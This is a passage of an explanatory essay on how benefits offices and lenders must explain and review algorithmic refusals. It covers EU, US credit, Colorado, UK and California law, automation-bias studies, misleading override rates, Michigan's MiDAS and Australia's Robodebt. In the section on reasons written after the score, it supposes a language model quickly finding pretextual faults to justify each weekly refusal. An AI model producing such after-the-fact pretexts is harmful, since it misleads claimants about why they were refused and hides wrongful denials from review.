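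Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, until 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether the delay covers Article 86, which appears among the Act's remedies and not those duties. A claimant could argue that she already has the right, but the office could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. She should not count on winning that argument before December 2027.

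### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 of the data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording this right as a permission to make such decisions when an exception applies. The exceptions would look much the same, but courts would have less reason to read them narrowly, as they tend to do with exceptions to a right. The Commission also wanted to let firms use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

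According to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi, the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the change. A later draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amended the article again but kept it as a right. The draft's preamble still allowed firms to automate a decision that a person could have made. This would help a phone operator more than the benefits office, because state benefits aren't provided under a contract.

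The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the change becomes law, the existing Article 22 applies.

The October position could also affect people who ask for explanations. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation could treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests only to cause harm. This should not affect a claimant who asks once to prepare an appeal, but it would give an office that dislikes such requests a new ground for refusing them.

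### American lenders and Colorado

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender cannot give as its reason only that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

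The regulation's official commentary requires lenders to name the factors that actually led to a refusal, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how those factors relate to repaying a loan. But a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. A lender can therefore comply without showing that the factors were good grounds for refusing her.

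The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if that reason did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check whether either circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if both circulars were withdrawn.

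Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers many more decisions, including those on jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Unlike the European right that CK used, the law applies even if a person makes the final decision, as long as software materially influenced that decision. Morrison Foerster (2026) lists scoring and ranking among the ways software can do this.

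After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to send an explanation. According to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), the explanation must state in plain language what the organisation decided and what part the software played. It must also say how to get more information about the software and what rights the person has, including the right to correct inaccurate data.

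The Colorado law does not clearly require an organisation to say why the software gave someone a particular score. An office might argue that it has described the software's role by writing "your score of 74 led us to refuse your claim". The state attorney general must define the required content in rules due by 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, organisations need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, and the right to correct data does not extend to the score itself. The law also exempts certain uses of software to prevent fraud, which may tempt an agency to describe a benefits model as a fraud tool.

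A person who receives no explanation cannot sue under the Colorado law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. But an applicant for credit can sue a lender under the federal Act.

### Three refusal letters

Consider again the claimant who sent six payslips, of which the software counted only two. Her claim scored 74. With all six payslips counted, the model would have given her 41, and the office would have paid her. The office could send her this letter:

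> Our algorithm has assessed your claim and did not approve it. We cannot give further details because the system is complex and confidential.

Or it could run SHAP and list the results, invented here:

> Your claim scored 74 points, and we refuse claims that score 70 or more. Past claims score 30 on average. Missing payslips added 38 points to your score, address changes added 3 and other information added 3.

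Or it could write:

> We have refused your claim because you have not proved your income. The benefit rules require a payslip for each of the six months before your claim. We counted payslips for September and October, but none for November to February. Software gave your claim 74 points out of 100, and an official refused it after seeing that score and a summary of your file. If the software had counted six payslips, your score would have been 41 and we would have paid you. We enclose a list of the information that the software used, including three address changes. Please tell us if any of it is wrong, or if you sent payslips that we have not counted. You can ask us for more information about the software. You have until 9 April to ask another official to review this decision. If you still disagree after the review, you can appeal to the tribunal.

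The table assumes that the European laws apply to the decision, and for American credit law it treats the claim as a loan application.

| Law | "Our algorithm" | Feature weights | Rule, facts, change and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, after the CK case | Fails | Doubtful, because it does not explain how the points arose or what would have changed the result | Probably passes, if true |
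| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails | Doubtful, because it gives the software's role but no ground for the decision | Probably passes |
| American credit law | Fails | Probably passes, if these were the principal factors | Passes, if it leaves out no principal factor |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Fails | Fails, because it does not mention her rights | Probably passes, depending on the attorney general's rules |

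The claimant learns something from the feature weights, but subtracting the 38 points for missing payslips would give her 36, not 41. She might also think she could lawfully lose a benefit for moving house. The letter with the rule says the office lacks payslips for four particular months. She knows she sent them, so the letter shows her the mistake even though it is wrong about her payslips.

That letter would mislead her if it left out a decisive factor, so the office should also run the model without her address changes. If the score fell only to 71, the software would still have refused her, and the office need only list the address changes in the enclosure. If it fell to 68, they were decisive too. The letter would then have to mention them, and the office would have to ask why it was refusing someone for a reason that the benefit rules do not recognise.

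The office should put these reasons in the first letter even where the law lets it wait for a request. The office sent the refusal on 10 March, and the claimant has 30 days to seek a review. If she asked for an explanation on 17 March, European data protection law would normally give the office a month to answer, so the reply could arrive on 17 April, eight days after her deadline.

### Reasons written after the score

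An official can also write a letter in the third form without having decided anything herself. Suppose the model refuses a claimant mainly because of his postcode. The official sees the score, searches his file for grounds to refuse him, and finds that he forgot to sign one page. She writes that the rules require a signature on every page and that his claim is incomplete. Both statements are true, but if the score had been 40, the office would have paid him without looking at the page.

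An official who searches a file for a ground will often find one. Suppose the benefit has ten formal requirements, and 5% of the people who otherwise qualify make a slip on each, independently. The chance that a given person has made at least one slip is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The official could therefore find a mistake in the claims of two in five of the people who should receive the money. If a language model drafted the letters, it could find such mistakes for all 20 weekly refusals within minutes. An auditor can expose the practice by looking for the same mistakes in approved claims. If the office pays many people who left a page unsigned, the missing signature does not explain why it refused this man.

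Courts that review public decisions distrust reasons given afterwards. In the 1990s, Westminster City Council in London refused to house a man named Ermakov, who said that harassment had driven his family out of Greece. The council's letter said it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. When he went to court, the official who had made the decision said instead that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if they had been harassed. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council replace its reason and quashed the decision. English courts may accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons, but they are very reluctant to accept new ones.

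In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The record showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The voting-rights reason might have been adequate if it had been genuine, but the court found it was contrived to justify a decision the secretary had made on other grounds.

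Late reasons also harm the person directly. A claimant uses the refusal letter to decide whether to appeal and what evidence to present. If the office changes its reason at the hearing, she has prepared the wrong case. Writing the reasons before sending the letter also gives the official a chance to notice that they do not support a refusal, without yet having a decision to defend.

After a case is sent back, the office can make a new decision on the new ground and let the claimant respond to it. The man with the unsigned page, for example, could sign it the same day. The office might object that if the new ground is valid, sending the case back only delays a second refusal, and sometimes that is true.

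Under opaque triage, officials are less likely to invent reasons, because they decide without seeing the score. An official who cannot find a ground for refusal has to approve the claim or ask for the missing evidence.

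## Human review and appeal

A benefits office can have an official check each of the model's refusals before the letter goes out, and it can let claimants appeal afterwards. The check can protect everyone the model would refuse, while an appeal helps only the people who bring one. Both depend on a reviewer who is able and willing to reject the model's result.

### How people use scores

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. It concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They accept wrong recommendations, and when they override the software, they often do so in the wrong cases.

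Later experiments have found both faults. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and in the last of the three, the researchers made its assessment contradict the statements. In that case, 66.2% of participants who gave their judgment before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the answer first. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, found a smaller effect. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong answer first rated the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for the others.

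Even trained reviewers can defer to wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

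In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Some had to submit the recommendation they received, and others could adjust it first. Those who could adjust it did so 63% of the time, and the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. They adjusted the worst recommendations slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts, so they were least useful as a safeguard when the recommendation was most wrong.

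These participants had only the information that the model had already used, whereas a benefits official can look at the payslips. That difference may matter a great deal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations and that some do better than the algorithm. Those judges appear to have used facts in the case reports that the algorithm lacked, such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances. But the review also cites a study in which a defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice.

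Evidence that people defer to automated systems is also weaker when they are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four that found no automation bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions found much less.

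Even professionals who do not always defer to AI advice may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, equally often whether the AI was fair or biased.

### What makes a review real

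According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions. The office controls all of these to some extent. Its reviewing official needs four things:

- Enough time to read the file, which takes about ten minutes. An official who confirms a refusal in 40 seconds has not read six payslips.
- The authority to pay the claim without asking a manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the software must not harm her career, as it could if managers ranked staff by how many cases they closed.
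- The claimant's original documents. If she sees only a summary that the same software prepared, it will repeat the software's mistakes.
- A first judgement of her own, which she writes down before she sees the score.

Having the reviewer judge a case before she sees the model's score is not enough if she can revise her judgement afterwards. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 66.2% of the participants who judged first were right about the case the AI got wrong. After the researchers showed them the AI's answer and asked them to confirm or change their own, only 43.2% were right. The office should therefore store the first judgement. If it conflicts with the model's, a second official who has not seen the score can decide.

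Judging before seeing the AI's answer has a drawback, because people did better with the answer in front of them when it was right. In the two cases where it was, 63.2% of the people who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. But an official who agrees with a correct refusal because she has seen the score adds nothing to the decision, and the office employs her to find the wrong refusals. If her decision differs from the model's on five of the week's 20 refusals, the second readings take 50 minutes.

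Officials' attitudes to automation also affect how well they review its output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures an AI had extracted from emissions tables. Those who distrusted automation changed more entries, including correct ones, and those who liked it missed more errors. Encountering three errors at the start barely affected how anyone checked the rest. Training with known errors, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, may therefore work only if someone tells officials afterwards which errors they missed.

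### Why override rates mislead

Managers can easily count how often officials override the software. In Catalonia, officials reportedly disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. That low rate would be reassuring if the tool were nearly always right, but according to Agudo and colleagues, only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The 3.2% also covers low-risk ratings, which may be more accurate, so the figure does not show whether officials are careful.

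Suppose three offices each review 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong refusals overridden | Correct refusals overridden | Override rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90 |
| Southern office | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Western office | 30 | 0 | 3% | 70 |

The northern and southern offices have the same override rate, which also matches the true error rate. But the northern office would have done as well by choosing 100 files at random. The western office overrides far less but leaves fewer people wrongly refused than the northern one. To tell such offices apart, a manager has to know which decisions were correct. She can mix old claims with established outcomes into the files under review, as in the test of explanation tools described earlier, and count separately how many wrong refusals officials catch and how many correct refusals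 they overturn.

### When a score counts as the decision

European courts have had to decide whether a score itself counts as a decision when a person formally acts on it. A German woman, known in court papers as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

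In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation if the recipient relies heavily on the score. The German court in the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave applicants without an explanation from anyone, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

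Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies. Even when one does, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The court treated these as minimum safeguards even under the exception for automation authorised by law, which is the one a public benefits office would most likely need.

Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. A bank that often lends to people with low scores could argue that it does not draw strongly on the scores. Its override rate would then become evidence in court, though the northern office shows that this rate may mean little. The benefits office also differs from SCHUFA because the same organisation both obtains the score and makes the decision. A claimant would have to show from the office's records that its officials merely confirm the model's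 output.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Better together* explains, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice and respond to anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are now due to apply to the benefits model from December 2027.

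A provider can build a function that lets an official reverse a refusal, but it cannot give the official enough time to decide whether to use it. The Act also does not prescribe a test of whether overseers catch errors. Green proposes that, before putting a system into use, an agency should have to justify using the software at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works.

Some developers adopt a simpler rule. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a humanitarian aid distribution model that may queue cases for people but never reject anyone itself. This rules out fully automated refusals, though a person may still confirm whatever reaches the front of the queue.

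### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made some decisions entirely by computer and others with some human review during the same period. It began using its MiDAS system to detect fraud in October 2013. The state had cut spending after the recession, and its auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015.

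The state then re-examined 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was also reviewing roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had been involved. Government Technology described the error rate in that group as lower but still significant. The completed state review reportedly found an error rate of 44% in that group, compared with 85% in a larger set of fully automated cases.

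Staff may have prevented some errors, but the comparison cannot show how many, because the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. Even if staff involvement accounted for the whole improvement, it still left nearly half of those accusations wrong. In August 2015, the agency stopped automating fraud findings and had trained staff make them instead.

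People accused of fraud by MiDAS could appeal in principle, but the agency often sent its questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated silence as a reason to find fraud. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that poor notice had prevented people from appealing in time. Few appeals got through, but fraud findings reportedly survived in only 8% of them, which was a clear warning to the agency.

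### From notice to remedy

Claimants can't appeal effectively unless the notice reaches them and explains the decision. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the Michigan auditor wanted the agency to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. The time limit for an appeal should run from the day the claimant could reasonably have read the notice, not from the day the software produced it.

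The benefits office gives a claimant 30 days to seek a review. That may be enough time to ask an employer for missing payslips, but not if she is in hospital, so the office needs to accept late requests when there is a good reason for the delay. The time limit lets the office close its files, but it should not stop the office from correcting a fault it discovers itself.

Whether a decision takes effect during the appeal can matter more than the final result. An office that wants to stop a benefit can keep paying it until the appeal ends. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because a person who is entitled to them may have nothing else to live on. Suspending the refusal of a new claim would not give the claimant any money. The office could make a provisional payment instead, but it would not recover all of the money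 from people who lose. If the office says a person owes it money, it can wait until the appeal ends to collect.

The burden of proof also depends on the type of decision. A person who claims a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies. If the office accuses her of fraud or says she owes money, the office should have to prove it. A score of 74 should not shift the burden in either case, because it only means that her claim resembles others the office has refused.

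The appeal needs a decision-maker who took no part in the refusal and does not report to the official who signed it. This officer should decide the claim afresh on the evidence, so that an appeal can succeed even when the model is opaque. The officer could not defend or refute the score of 74, because nobody can say in ordinary terms what produced it. For the claimant whose electronic payslips the software missed, the officer only has to check what the benefit rules require and whether the documents meet it. The rules require six payslips and the claimant sent six, so the officer orders payment without having to explain the score.

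A fresh decision also helps the man whom the model refused because of his postcode. The officer finds that he meets every condition and pays him. But she has no reason to ask about his postcode, so she may never discover why the model refused him, and it will go on refusing his neighbours.

Human review also needs a rule and evidence that exist apart from the model. A loan applicant, for example, has no entitlement that a reviewer could establish from payslips. The reviewer can correct wrong data and make a separate estimate of the risk, but cannot show that the model's estimate was wrong.

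If the claimant wins, the office has to undo as much of the harm as possible. It pays her from the date the money was due and corrects her record. If it accused her of fraud, it also withdraws the accusation and notifies any other agency it had told. It then has to look for similar cases. The appeal officer now has a reason to compare the six payslips with the two the software counted. Once the officer has found the fault, the office can search its decision records for everyone who sent electronic payslips and reopen their refusals.

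### The errors nobody appeals

Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 yearly refusals are wrong, twice the rate assumed at the start. If one person in ten appeals, regardless of merit, the office hears 100 appeals. About ten come from people it wrongly refused, so even if all ten win, 90 errors remain undetected.

The share of appeals that succeed does not reveal the error rate unless people are equally likely to appeal whether or not the decision was wrong. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and that 30% of those wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the others. The office then hears 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If only the justified appeals succeed, the success rate is 40%, although only 10% of refusals were wrong. The success rate can also understate the error rate if the people with the strongest cases are too ill to write or did not receive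 proper notice.

Random rechecking does not depend on who complains. The office draws 200 of the 1,000 refusals at random, and officials decide them again from the files. If 20 prove wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.042,

or roughly four percentage points either way. The office can conclude that it wrongly refused somewhere between 60 and 140 people. The work takes 33 hours at ten minutes a file.

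Rechecking also corrects the 20 errors it finds, about two of which appeals would have corrected anyway. That still leaves 72 people wrongly refused. Reading the 720 refusals that neither an appeal officer nor a rechecker has seen would take another 120 hours, or an hour and forty minutes for each person who gets her money. An office that has found an error rate of 10% would struggle to justify leaving those refusals unread.

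The people who recheck the claims should not see the score or the first decision, for the same reasons that apply to the officials who review claims beforehand. They also have to apply the law and not just repeat the software's calculation, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to claim back welfare payments. Previously, if the tax records didn't match the income a person had reported, staff had a reason to investigate, for example by contacting an employer. Under the new scheme, the person had to explain the mismatch. If she did not provide enough evidence, the system divided her annual income by the number of fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

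Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed a benefit. She truthfully reported earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Averaging turns this into $1,000 in all 26:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |

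If the benefit were $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, she would be entitled to the full $500 in each fortnight of the second half. The averaged figures would reduce this to $100. The system would therefore calculate a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200, although she owed nothing.

The rule was unlawful, even though anyone can understand it and the government could have given every person a complete and faithful explanation of their debt. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, and an annual average is evidence of that only if the person's income was steady. People also had to disprove debts with payslips that were sometimes several years old. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn that when organisations automate decisions, they lose the common sense that frontline staff use as a check. An official who phoned the employer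 would have learned when the woman stopped working.

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings in those cases and did not appeal to the tribunal's higher division, which published its decisions. The lower-level rulings were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases, so it kept issuing debts calculated the same way. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government dropped it before the court could rule.

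The government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that it had no proper basis for such a debt. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

To stop Robodebt, the tribunal's reasoning had to reach someone who could end the whole scheme. Better explanations would not have stopped it, and neither would more individual appeals of the same kind. An office can send the reasons for every appeal it loses to an official outside the programme, who must decide within a fixed time whether they apply to other people. If they do, the office must correct those people's cases or appeal against the ruling. Publishing the rulings without names would let other claimants and their lawyers use them too.

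### Review rights in Britain, California and Colorado

New laws give people a right to human review of some automated decisions, but the laws define those decisions differently. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) compares two American laws.

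| | United Kingdom | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Decisions covered | Significant ones without meaningful human involvement | Significant ones in which software substantially replaces human decision-making | Consequential ones that software materially influences |
| Public benefits | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
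| Main right | To put one's case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | To opt out of the software, unless the business offers an appeal to a person | To meaningful human review after an adverse result |

A British claimant would have to argue that the 40-second confirmation was not meaningful human involvement. A claimant in Colorado would not need to, because the score influenced the decision. A trained person with actual authority to override the software would review the decision, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). However, the state might argue that the law's exemption for fraud prevention covers a system like MiDAS.

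California's opt-out could protect people before a decision, including those who would never appeal. But a business can avoid offering it by providing a human appeal, which is probably cheaper if only one person in ten appeals.

None of the three laws expressly requires the reviewer to form a judgement before seeing the score. British benefit claimants have an older and stronger protection in ordinary social security law. They can ask the department to reconsider a refusal and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which decides from the evidence whether they qualify. They have this right however much of the first decision was automated.
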